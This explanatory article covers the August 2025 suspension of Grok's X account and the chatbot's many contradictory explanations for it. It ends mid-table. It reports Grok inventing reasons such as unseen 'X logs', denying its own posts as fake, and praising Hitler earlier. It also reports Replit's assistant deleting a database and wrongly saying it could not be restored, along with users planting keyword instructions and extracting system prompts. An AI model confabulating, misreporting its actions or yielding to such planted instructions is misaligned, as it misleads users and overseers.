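# The August 2025 suspension of Grok's account on X

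## What happened on 11 August 2025

On Monday 11 August 2025, the social network X, formerly Twitter, suspended the account of the AI chatbot Grok. Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, had built Grok and had bought X less than five months earlier. The account came back after between 15 and 30 minutes. When users asked Grok what had happened, it gave several incompatible reasons. The best known was that it had been suspended for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error". Neither he nor X explained the error, and nobody has established the cause since.

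### Grok, xAI and X

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok that November. According to PolitiFact, he wanted an alternative to chatbots that he considered left-leaning. He had bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. On 28 March 2025 he announced that xAI had acquired X in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion after debt and xAI at $80 billion. The deal made xAI the parent company of the platform that moderated Grok's account.

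The company was still called xAI in August 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over in February 2026. It was renamed SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Three months later, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

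Grok is the name of both the chatbot and the large language model underneath it. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text. It writes an answer piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation at each step. Dodds notes in *Musk's Grok calls Trump the 'most notorious' criminal in DC* that such chatbots often give different users inconsistent answers and sometimes invent facts. Two people who ask Grok the same question a minute apart may get opposite replies, and there is no reason to treat either as Grok's settled view.

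The operator of a chatbot also places a system prompt before every conversation. This is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, about things like tone and which sources to trust. Editing the prompt is much quicker than retraining the model, but it can easily introduce faults, as happened at xAI several times in 2025.

Besides its own app and website, Grok has an account on X, @grok, which answers in public. A user replies to somebody's post, tags @grok and adds a question such as "is this real?". The answer appears in the same thread, often in under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. X users had come to rely on these answers for checking facts and arguing with one another (Rizwan, 2025, *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears*). *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (AFP, 2025) linked the habit to the platforms' shrinking reliance on human fact-checkers.

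Grok was not a reliable fact-checker. Rizwan's outlet, BOOM, had examined its answers about India's military operation of May 2025 and found that it misidentified people in images and accepted manipulated pictures as genuine. In early August, Grok repeatedly described an AFP photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza, taken on 2 August, as an old picture from Yemen. Gizmodo (2025) reported that social media accounts then used the false answer to accuse a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation.

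A platform can delete a post it objects to without taking the whole account offline, as a suspension does. Most suspended users lose their profile and the ability to post. Suspending @grok also shut down the public answering service that xAI had set up on X, which large numbers of people used all day.

### Three failures earlier in 2025

By August, xAI had already had to explain Grok's behaviour three times that year. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to disregard sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee working at xAI who had pushed the change through without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

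In May the account's answers to unrelated questions began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. The company attributed this to an "unauthorized modification". It promised to increase monitoring, tighten control over who could edit the system prompt, and publish the prompt.

The worst failure came on 8 July, when replies from @grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. In some of them, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). xAI took the chatbot offline for a time and later apologised. It traced the fault to an update "upstream of the @grok bot", meaning in the software that feeds the model rather than in the model itself. Willison (2025) reproduced the company's statement, with the instructions xAI blamed. These included instructions not to be afraid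 of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of whatever post Grok was answering.

These explanations come from xAI, and outsiders could check them only in part. xAI blamed a specific line of text or an update that someone had made to the instructions and code around the model, which could be fixed quickly. It gave no comparable explanation for the August suspension.

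The July episode also shows that the company could deal with offensive output without suspending the account. It switched Grok off, removed posts and published statements through @grok. Rizwan quotes one of them, an assurance that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

### What the account had been posting

Several strands of Grok's output in the months and days before 11 August later turned up as possible reasons for the suspension.

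The remarks about Gaza were the oldest. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) dates them to March 2025, when users were asking the chatbot leading questions. One asked it to name, in a single word, a country that "justifies killing children and babies", and Grok answered Israel. If that date is right, Grok had been giving answers of this kind for about five months without X suspending its account. That makes them a less obvious trigger, but a burst of complaints or an automated filter could still have led to a suspension over them in August.

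Al-Sibai, in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, looked for the original statement about Israel that Grok's replies gave as the reason for the suspension and could not find it. X may have deleted it, or Grok's replies after the account returned may have described a post that never existed.

Grok had made the remarks about Trump only hours earlier. Dodds dates them to Sunday 10 and Monday 11 August, as Trump was announcing that he would put Washington's police under federal control and send in the National Guard. One user had asked Grok whether violent crime in the city was falling, and another had asked who its most notorious criminal was. Grok answered both questions in one post, which The Daily Beast printed in *Musk's Grok Chatbot Crowns 'The Most Notorious Criminal' in D.C* (2025). Grok said that violent crime was down 26 percent for the year to date and that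 the most notorious criminal, "based on convictions and notoriety", was Trump, with 34 felony convictions in New York. The post later disappeared from X. Grok was no more consistent on this subject than on others. Dodds found replies in which it denied its earlier words about Trump, and one in which it named Hunter Biden, the son of the former president, as the most notorious criminal.

Grok also identified a photograph of a cloudy sky and another of a metal coupling as each being a "dog whistle" for antisemitic ideas, meaning a coded signal that only the intended audience recognises. This may have been an overcorrection after July, but nobody at xAI has confirmed that. Al-Sibai places the behaviour in the days leading up to the suspension but gives no dates for individual replies, and other coverage says it started only after the account returned. The behaviour could have contributed to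 the suspension only if Al-Sibai's dating is right, and even then the only evidence for a link would be the order of events.

### The suspension and the return

Users noticed on Monday afternoon that the @grok page had gone, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended For Accusing Israel*. The page now showed the words "Account suspended" and X's standard line that it suspends accounts which violate its rules. It did not mention a specific rule, such as X's hateful conduct policy, which forbids attacks on people on grounds including race, ethnicity, national origin or religion. Screenshots spread within minutes, many of them posted by amused users.

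The suspension took place on Monday, 11 August. Dodds puts it on Sunday, but the other reports give Monday, and NDTV (2025) embedded posts about it from both Musk and @grok dated 11 August. The hour is harder to establish. The New Republic's *Musk's Grok AI Tool Taken Offline for Calling Out Israel's Genocide* (2025) includes a screenshot of a reply, stamped 7:14 p.m., in which Grok described the account as restored. The stamp has no time zone, so it shows only that X had lifted the suspension by early evening where the screenshot was taken.

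Estimates of the suspension's length differ, but 15 to 20 minutes would fit all of them. Rolling Stone reported roughly 15 minutes, a figure that Herbert (2025) repeats in *Elon Musk's Grok claims it was suspended from X for accusing Israel*, and Maheshwari's *Elon Musk's Grok Suspended From X For This Reason* gives about the same. The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Elon's Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again* gives around 20 minutes, and Middle East Eye's *Musk's AI chatbot briefly suspended 'for saying Israel is committing genocide'* says the account was back within 20. Gizmodo, relying on users, put it at under 30. X published no times, so the figures presumably depend on when people happened to load the page.

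Mediaite found that @grok's last post before it went offline was a reply to a pornographic account that had posted a video of a woman engaged in a sexual act. The post did not concern Gaza or Trump. Herbert, again relaying Rolling Stone, adds that a user had asked Grok to identify the woman. Naming someone in such a video could plausibly have broken X's rules on intimate images and private information. But @grok replies to users constantly, so its last reply may have been unrelated to the suspension. Herbert also observed that the account kept naming performers in such videos after its return, which would be odd if X had suspended it for doing so.

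The account's verification badge was different when the account returned, but reports disagree on how. The news site Business Insider, which The Daily Beast quotes, reported that the account was "initially unverified", meaning that it lacked the check mark X displays beside a verified name. Herbert describes a missing blue check mark that soon reappeared. Maheshwari writes that the account had previously carried a gold check mark, which showed its affiliation with xAI, and returned with an ordinary blue one. Users pointed this out to Musk, and the gold mark and the xAI label came back. The account could have returned with no badge, then gained a blue one and later the gold, but none of these reporters described all three stages. The changes would fit a restoration that brought back the account before its special status, but they don't explain why X had suspended it.

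An explicit video also appeared at the top of the account's replies. Business Insider reported this too, but later accounts exaggerated it slightly. NDTV described the video as "affixed" to the timeline, and Maheshwari described it as flooding the timeline. The video was probably there because X's page of an account's replies shows each one with the post it answers, newest first. The account's last reply before the suspension was to a pornographic video, so that video would have been the first thing visitors saw when the page reopened. It need not have been a separate malfunction or a prank.

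The account then posted, according to AFP, "Zup beaches, I'm back and more based than ever!" "Based" is internet slang for not caring what others think. On Sunday evening, when the posts about Trump were already circulating, Musk had written that Grok "does need to be more based, and will be". It is unclear whether the model generated the announcement or an xAI employee wrote it, since the company had also used the @grok account for its own statements in July.

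The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) reported that another post that Monday boasted that Grok had climbed from 56th to fifth place in the App Store within a week, and criticized Google. The Hill asked X's press office about the suspension and got no immediate reply. Meanwhile, users were asking @grok about it.

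## What Grok said about the suspension and about Gaza

The most widely shared reply was to a user who had asked @grok why "they" had suspended its account. Grok answered that the suspension happened "after I stated that Israel and the US are committing genocide in Gaza". To support this claim, it cited the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, along with UN experts, Amnesty International and Israeli rights groups such as B'Tselem. The reply had almost 111,000 views in the screenshot that The New Republic printed.

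Grok gave other users the same explanation in nearly the same words. PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool* quotes a version that ends "Free speech tested, but I'm back." According to NBC News' *xAI's Grok offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline*, Grok repeated the claim without prompting, although most of the examples in other reports are answers to users' questions. Grok also gave some users quite different reasons that same day.

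### The explanations side by side

*Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (Rizwan, 2025) collects Grok's replies in three languages, and NDTV (2025) embeds several posts in full. *xAI's chatbot Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post* (Daily Sabah, 2025) and *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (Arab News, 2025) quote others. The table combines these with replies quoted by the outlets already mentioned.

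| Reason Grok gave | Wording | Language | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide statement flagged as hate speech | "generated content flagged as violating hateful conduct rules" | English | NDTV |
| Automated flag on a reply citing the ICJ | "an automated flag on a response citing ICJ reports on Gaza" | English | Daily Sabah |
| Mass reports | "primarily from pro-Israel users and advocacy groups, per X logs" | English | The New Arab |
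| Antisemitic replies | "responses seen as antisemitic—echoing the July 2025 incident" | English | NDTV |
| US homicide statistics | "quoting FBI/BJS stats on homicide rates by race" | French, in X's translation | Rizwan |
| Bugs or mass reports | "bugs or mass reports" | Portuguese, in translation | Rizwan |
| Naming a person in pornography | "identifying an individual in adult content" | English | Herbert |
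| Unspecified offensive posts | "due to inappropriate posts, but xAI has removed them" | English | Gizmodo |
| Technical fault | "platform glitch" | English | Arab News |
| No suspension at all | "I'm back and was never suspended. The screenshot is fake" | English | NDTV |

Even when Grok attributed the suspension to its statement about Gaza, its explanations varied. It said in some replies that an automated filter had caught the statement, and in others that hostile users had reported it in large numbers. The most specific reply, which mentioned "X logs", accused affiliates of AIPAC, an American pro-Israel lobbying group, of coordinating the complaints. Grok did not quote from any such logs. The New Arab noted that the reply soon disappeared, and that Grok then went back to describing its statement as "misflagged as hate speech".

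Grok also used the word "glitch" in two different explanations of the suspension. In the one Arab News quotes, the platform had malfunctioned, so Grok had done nothing wrong. In the one Al-Sibai quotes, a glitch had caused Grok to write "inappropriate posts that violated X's hate speech rules", which would make the suspension an ordinary penalty. In another reply quoted in her article, Grok gave the "earlier incidents in July" as a further cause.

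Rizwan gives only one example each of Grok's French and Portuguese replies, which is too little evidence to show that its answers depended on the language. Grok also gave English speakers several incompatible answers.

In the reply about adult content, Grok cited X's policy against sharing intimate material without consent and added that X had lifted the suspension "after refinements". This explanation at least resembles a real event, since the account's last reply before it went offline was about a pornographic video. But Harikrishnan (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Brief Suspension Amid Controversial Responses*, writes without giving a source that Grok had declined to identify the woman in that reply, which was later deleted. If he is right, Grok did not commit the cited offence in that post.

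Grok's denials were the easiest answers to disprove. It told one user that reports of a suspension were "likely misinformation", and told another that if the account were suspended, "I couldn't reply to you!" That reply proved only that the account was working again. In the denial that NDTV embedded, Grok called the screenshot of the suspended page fake but also attributed it to a real malfunction in July, which makes little sense. NDTV nevertheless introduced this answer by saying Grok had "clarified" the matter.

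In a later answer that was nearly right, Grok told The Hill that the reason for the suspension "remains unclear" because neither X nor xAI had issued an official statement. It then described what "Grok itself" had claimed in posts that no longer existed, as if summarising someone else. But it also stated as fact that X had flagged those posts under its hateful conduct rules, when the only known basis for this was Grok's own earlier replies.

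### The answers to AFP

*Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* quotes a longer explanation that Grok gave when a reporter for the news agency AFP questioned it on Tuesday 12 August. Grok said that an update in July had "loosened my filters" to make it more engaging and less "politically correct". It said this had led it to answer bluntly on subjects such as Gaza, which "triggered flags for 'hate speech.'" It also said that xAI had since adjusted its settings to make such incidents rarer.

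Grok then wrote, "Musk and xAI are censoring me," and accused them of "constantly fiddling with my settings" to control what it said about Gaza and other contentious topics. It said their professed concern about hate speech was a cover for avoiding controversies that might drive away advertisers or break X's rules.

Some of this matches the public record. NBC News reported that Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", and in July he had told users to expect different answers after an update. xAI had blamed that month's antisemitic posts partly on instructions about political correctness. But if Grok had been calling the war in Gaza a genocide since March, as The New Arab reported, the update is a poor explanation for its statements. In the exchange, only Grok's assertion links the update to the suspension.

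Grok had accused Musk before. After the "white genocide" posts in May, AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed its system prompt, and it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. In August, its accusations were inconsistent. While it was telling AFP about constant adjustments, Middle East Eye reported, it was also telling X users that nobody had reprogrammed it.

### Which replies survive

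Many of these replies have since disappeared. NBC News found that some were gone by Monday evening, and reported that the posts blaming the suspension on the genocide statement were no longer on X. According to The New Republic, the reply with almost 111,000 views was deleted, as was another in which Grok called a screenshot of it "fabricated".

The full text of that widely viewed reply survives in screenshots and in articles that quoted it. Herbert reproduces a screenshot from an account called AIPAC Tracker. Gizmodo could not verify the circulating screenshots, but there are good reasons to accept them. Mediaite printed the same wording while the story was breaking. When The Daily Beast asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to Musk's response to Grok's genocide claims and did not dispute that Grok had made them.

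Other replies are better documented because NDTV and Gizmodo embedded the posts from X. These include the two flat denials, the reply about antisemitism and the one about "inappropriate posts". The text of an embedded post normally stays on the news site even if the original later disappears.

Al-Sibai of the technology site Futurism could not find the post that supposedly caused the suspension. The surviving replies describe the post but do not reproduce it, and Grok wrote all of those descriptions after the account came back.

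It is also unclear who removed the replies, or why. The removed replies include posts in which Grok said Israel was committing genocide and one in which it denied this and called the screenshot fabricated, so the removals do not clearly point to an effort to suppress the genocide claim.

### Changing answers on genocide

That denial came in an exchange with Chris Brunet, an independent journalist, soon after the account returned. Grok told him, "No, Israel is not committing genocide in Gaza." It said that legal experts disagreed about intent, and that Israel's actions looked more like a war against Hamas than the systematic destruction of Palestinians. Brunet then posted a screenshot of the reply in which Grok had said the opposite. Grok called the image fabricated and wrote that, "after restoration", its "independent analysis of diverse viewpoints" had led it to conclude there was no genocide.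 Later in the same thread, it told a different user that Israel was committing genocide.

The phrase "after restoration" encouraged suspicion that xAI had altered the chatbot's opinions while the account was offline. If xAI did, the change was not very effective. Hundreds of users kept asking about Gaza, and Middle East Eye found that Grok still affirmed the charge in most of its posts and rejected it in some. Nobody appears to have counted the replies systematically, so "most" is a reporter's impression. Even so, this mix of answers fits the Brunet thread better than a single switch from one position to the other would.

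A third answer, which Daily Sabah prints in full, fell between these two. Grok noted that genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. It listed deaths, ruined infrastructure and starvation on one side, and Israel's claims of self-defence, aid and evacuations on the other. It concluded, "War crimes likely, but not proven genocide." Its death toll of "40k+" was about a year out of date; The New Arab put the figure at more than 61,000 that week.

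Daily Sabah and Arab News both present this as the position Grok moved to after its return, but it was one of several answers Grok was giving. Herbert, writing on the Tuesday, found Grok still describing the campaign as genocide, while The New Arab quotes replies in which Grok acknowledged "immense suffering" but said that events did not meet the legal definition.

### What the cited sources had found

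Grok named its authorities in almost every version of the genocide reply. They were real, but it did not report all of them accurately.

South Africa brought a case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023 under the Genocide Convention of 1948. The convention defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing members of a group, carried out with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. On 26 January 2024 the court ordered provisional measures, temporary orders meant to protect the rights in dispute until it decides the case. It told Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to prevent and punish incitement, and to allow humanitarian aid into Gaza. It issued further orders in March and May 2024.

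The court did not find in any of these orders that Israel was committing genocide. Before granting provisional measures, it considers whether the rights a state wants protected are at least plausible. In January 2024 it decided that some of them were, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later told the BBC that the judges had not decided that the claim of genocide itself was plausible. Lawyers still argue over how much the January decision implies about the facts, because the court reviewed casualty figures and statements by Israeli officials before making it.

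Grok described the ICJ's findings imprecisely. In one reply it cited "ICJ rulings of plausible genocide", which the court had not issued. In the "war crimes likely" answer it referred to a "plausible" risk, but the court had found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to rights it considered plausible. As of December 2026, the case is pending and the court has not ruled on whether Israel violated the Genocide Convention.

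Amnesty International and B'Tselem had gone much further than the court. In a December 2024 report, Amnesty concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza and was still committing it. It argued that a state can intend to destroy a group while also pursuing military aims. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, reached the same conclusion in *Our Genocide*, published on 28 July 2025, as did Physicians for Human Rights Israel on the same day. Grok reported B'Tselem's position correctly, but B'Tselem had published it only two weeks before X suspended the account, so Grok could not have cited the report in its remarks in March.

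Grok's reference to "UN experts" was accurate but vague. Several independent experts who report to the UN's Human Rights Council, but do not speak for the UN as a whole, had accused Israel of genocide. They included Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. A UN commission of inquiry also concluded that Israel had committed genocide, in September 2025, a month after Grok's replies.

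Israel and the United States both reject the charge of genocide, and Israel says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence after the attack of 7 October 2023. Grok had the least support for its claim that the United States was "committing" genocide. South Africa's case is against Israel alone, and Amnesty's and B'Tselem's conclusions were about Israel's conduct. Amnesty had warned that states which kept sending Israel arms risked becoming complicit, which is a different accusation from committing genocide. Grok's reply accused both countries of genocide, but a couple of sentences later it wrote only that American complicity "is widely alleged".

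## Why Grok could not know the reason

On the day of the suspension, Musk also wrote, in a post that The Hill quotes, "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." xAI's published information about the bot supports this. Grok bases its answers on the question and the surrounding thread, xAI's instructions, and any search results. The reason for a suspension is in X's enforcement records, which presumably show which rule or filter applied and whether a person or a program acted. No published evidence shows that Grok could read those records.

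### From question to answer

A user who posts "@grok why were you suspended?" implies that a suspension took place. One who asks "were you suspended over Gaza?" also suggests a reason.

Even small changes in a question's wording can change how Grok responds. In July 2025 Willison, an independent AI researcher, asked Grok 4 in its own app whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and demanded a one-word answer. It replied "Israel". When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and wrote a long reply with a comparison table.

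Users also usually ask the question in a thread that contains other people's posts. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 questions to @grok and its replies from March to May 2025, and found that users had posted 79.8% of the questions as replies in existing threads. On 11 August the thread might have included a joke about censorship, or a screenshot of something Grok had told somebody else. In its July statement, which Willison reproduces, xAI said the instruction about tone had made @grok prioritise "adhering to prior posts in the thread". The company deleted that instruction, but Grok still needs the thread to understand a question like "is this true?".

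xAI then adds its system prompt. A Chinese developer's post, *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), reproduces the English text that the company published in May 2025. At that time the bot worked in two stages. One stage produced an analysis of the post, and the next received the user's question with that analysis and wrote a reply of up to 750 characters. xAI instructed the model to answer in the language of the question, to be "extremely skeptical" and to treat the analysis as "a first-pass internet search", not as its own beliefs. It also told the model to express uncertainty when unsure, which few of the August replies did.

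The prompt may have changed by August, since xAI reworked the system after the antisemitic posts in July. The published files are also an imperfect guide to the prompt. Willison found that they had never included the line about political correctness that xAI blamed for those posts.

The time of the question matters because the chatbot searches posts and web pages for material, a step called retrieval. Willison wrote in February 2025 that Grok 3 apparently searched X for relevant posts as part of every response. If the bot still did so in August, a user who asked within minutes of its return would have got an answer based largely on guesses and jokes. By the next morning, the search would have found news reports. It could also have found different posts for a question in French or Portuguese than for one in English.

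Finally, the model writes the reply, usually with some randomness in how it picks each piece of text, so the same input can produce different answers. Early words also affect everything after them. If the reply begins by saying that X "flagged" a post, the rest has to explain which post and why, whereas a reply that begins with a "glitch" doesn't have to mention an offending post. Most users would not have noticed that the answers varied. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users in their sample had called on Grok only once, and that its replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked.

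### Grok as a reader of news about Grok

Grok's answer to The Hill is the clearest sign of retrieval in August. It called the cause unclear and mentioned posts that had since disappeared. The model could not have learned about these events in training because they had just happened. Other late replies repeated Musk's remark that the suspension was an error. The answer to The Hill did not, so either the search did not return his post or the model did not treat it as an official statement.

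Retrieval explains the flat denials less well, because X was full of posts about the suspension by then and a search should have found them. Grok's argument that a suspended account could not reply looks more like a guess based on the fact that it was replying. xAI has not published the searches behind any of these replies, so where they came from can only be inferred.

Firmer evidence comes from 15 July, when xAI acknowledged two faults in Grok 4 in a statement that Willison quotes. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a subject, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said.

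Grok sometimes searched for its own earlier views too. Willison shows a screenshot from a user who asked Grok 4 the same question about Israel and the Palestinians, again for a one-word answer. Grok searched X for its own posts, found no recent ones on the subject, and then searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". It answered "Palestine". In Willison's own test, Grok had searched for Musk's posts before answering "Israel".

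The surname fault was a feedback loop in which Grok called itself MechaHitler, users spread the joke, and a search returned it to Grok as information about its name. Users can also create a similar effect deliberately. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted an instruction on X alongside an invented keyword, and anyone who then gave Grok the keyword received a haiku praising an AI service called Glif.

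The same thing could easily have happened after the suspension. Grok's replies attributed it to the chatbot's remarks about Gaza, users posted screenshots of those replies, and news sites quoted them. A later search would have found many pages with that explanation, all based on those replies. Grok's statement to The Hill that X had flagged the posts under the hateful conduct policy may have come from such a loop, but nobody has traced the source of any individual reply.

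xAI responded to the July faults by changing its prompts, and said that a fix to the model itself was in the works, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). One new line required that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". This may explain the "independent analysis of diverse viewpoints" in Grok's reply to Chris Brunet, which had fed suspicions of tampering. The first two words were already in a published prompt four weeks earlier, and Grok 4's instructions also called for sources representing all parties. The model could have been echoing these instructions, if the bot on X had them too.

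Another line instructed Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity or behaviour, and to avoid searching for them. It is not known whether xAI gave the @grok account the same rule. If it did, the rule would not have helped Grok explain the suspension, because a search could find only other people's guesses, and without one the model had only its training, which ended before the suspension.

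### The "X logs"

In the May prompt for the Grok app, xAI says the chatbot can examine profiles and posts on X, read files that users upload, search X and the web, and remember earlier conversations. The list does not mention moderation records. xAI owned X and could have built a private connection to them, but a chatbot reading one record is unlikely to have given so many incompatible reasons.

Grok's claim that mass reports had caused the suspension, "per X logs", is therefore best read as confabulation, a fluent, confident explanation produced without access to the facts it describes. Suspensions often do follow complaints, and people who explain them often cite records, so Grok was likely to produce the phrase whether or not it had access to any logs. The phrase also fits a wider pattern of vague sourcing in Grok's answers. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of 30,390 fact-checking requests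 to Grok, found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches.

Grok had no better information about its own posts. In July 2025 it replied to a user in the first person as if it were Musk, then told several people that a screenshot of the reply was fake. The reporter Kat Tenbarge wrote in Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* that she had a screen recording of the original. Grok's denials after the suspension repeated this mistake almost exactly.

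### Should anyone ask a chatbot what went wrong?

Two journalists used the suspension to argue against asking chatbots to explain their own behavior. One of them, Adi Robertson, wrote in The Verge that a chatbot produces text that suits the question, so its account of its own failure may be just a plausible story. She thought companies should disclose how their systems work, since users cannot reliably learn this by questioning a chatbot.

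Benj Edwards of Ars Technica criticised an NBC News headline about Grok's "political explanations" for treating the chatbot as a person with a consistent point of view. He also pointed out that a commercial chatbot is usually several programs working together, and that the model writing the answers may have no information about what a separate moderation program has done. The model writing Grok's posts may therefore have had no information about why X suspended its account.

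Edwards's other example was Replit's coding assistant, which had deleted a user's database that July. When the user, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could restore it, the assistant told him that this was impossible, but the restore function worked when he tried it. Edwards argued that when users ask questions in alarm, the assistant is more likely to confirm their fears.

However, questioning a chatbot has sometimes exposed real secrets. According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, people used carefully worded requests to extract the instructions for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, including one to keep its internal name, Sydney, confidential. Similarly, MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that users found xAI's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump by switching on Grok's "Think" setting, which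 displays its reasoning.

A model can reveal its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it answers from, and it can copy that text out, but the result needs checking. When a user appeared to extract parts of the prompt for Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison warned that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. Getting the same wording in several fresh conversations is a good sign, and confirmation from the company is better still. Grok could have revealed the reason for its suspension this way only if someone at xAI had written it into the prompt, and its answers would then probably have agreed with one another.

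### Experiments on introspection

Some of the most direct tests of whether language models can report on their own workings came after Edwards and Robertson wrote. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments first published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Because a true report and a confabulation can read exactly alike, Lindsey planted something in the model and checked whether the model could detect it.

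He recorded Claude's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, as it prepared to answer a request such as "Tell me about dust". He then subtracted the average activations for other words and used the difference as the pattern for the concept of dust. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and remained coherent.

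Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even with the best settings. Its successes are hard to attribute to luck, because in 100 control trials without an injection, none of the models that Anthropic had released to the public falsely reported one. Lindsey cautions that the model may have invented other details in its successful answers, such as how the thought felt.

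Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to a chatbot explaining its own words. He forced an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply, then asked about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answers evidently depended on something internal, but Lindsey could manipulate that to make Claude claim a word it had not chosen.

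*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that such results show less than they seem to. In Lindsey's main test, a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd, without recognising that anyone had altered its activations. The paper added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with freely downloadable weights often mistook this for a change to their activations, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Claude was not tested, because outsiders cannot alter its activations.

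They also re-examined a test in which models had to predict, using three categories, how strongly their activations favoured a memorised fact over a contradictory one in the prompt. On one version of the task, Meta's Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Google's Gemma 3-27B 48%. A simple classifier given only two words from each example, with no access to the later processing, scored 50% and 57%. A model could therefore do as well as these two did without examining its own activations.

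Later work has not settled the dispute. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed hidden activations while keeping the visible text the same, and concluded that models do process information about their internal states before reporting on them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

These experiments concern events inside a model while it is producing an answer, but X suspended Grok's account through a system outside the model. Even perfect introspection could not have revealed X's reason to Grok, though it might have let Grok report that it was guessing.

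### The "apology" of January 2026

Some news outlets made the same mistake less than five months later. Grok had been producing sexualised images of real people on X, including children, and in early January these outlets ran headlines saying it had "apologized". Kyle Orland of Ars Technica traced the apology to a user who had asked Grok to write a heartfelt one.

The confusion was understandable, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* had reported a real apology from the same account. xAI's staff used it in July 2025 to "deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced". The model generated the January text, and xAI had not issued it as a statement. Orland also found that Grok had written a defiant non-apology about the images when another user asked for one.

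## Musk's "dumb error" and how X moderates its own chatbot

Musk commented on the suspension twice on 11 August, both times in replies to posts on X. In one reply, which Gizmodo embedded, he told a user who had pointed out the suspension, "Man, we sure shoot ourselves in the foot a lot!" In the other, he responded to Grok's claim that X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide. "It was just a dumb error," Musk wrote. "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

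When The Daily Beast asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to the second reply. X did not immediately respond to Gizmodo or The Hill.

Mediaite's *Grok Rips Elon Musk's Leadership of AI* took the second reply as a denial that the Gaza remarks had led to the suspension. Musk may have meant that, but his words don't rule out the remarks as the cause. If a filter had wrongly flagged a post about Gaza, "a dumb error" would be a fair description. Al Bawaba's *Elon Musk Grok chatbot faces brief suspension drama on X* says he blamed miscommunication between the X and xAI teams, and NDTV says he blamed "internal misunderstandings". Neither of his two posts mentions either explanation, though the "we" in the first could cover both companies.

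An error could mean that software wrongly flagged the account, that many user reports triggered a penalty, or that an employee made a mistake. It could also mean that X's systems correctly applied a rule to an account nobody at the company wanted to suspend. How likely each is depends on how X normally suspends accounts.

### How X enforces its rules

X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) describes two kinds of automated detection. Machine learning models, some of them trained on past violations, identify posts that probably break a rule. Simpler "heuristics" detect text patterns or keywords, which lets X react quickly to new kinds of abuse. Depending on how accurate X expects a model to be, the system either acts by itself or sends the post to a human reviewer. User reports can also send a post to a reviewer. X has reported a moderation staff of 1,275 people worldwide.

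Suspension is among X's most severe penalties. X can instead hide a post from searches and recommendations, make the user delete it, or temporarily make the account read-only. Suspended users can appeal through a form.

X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* has the latest worldwide figures, which cover July to December 2024. They show that software and people suspend accounts for very different reasons.

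| Policy | Accounts suspended | By software | By people |
|---|---|---|---|
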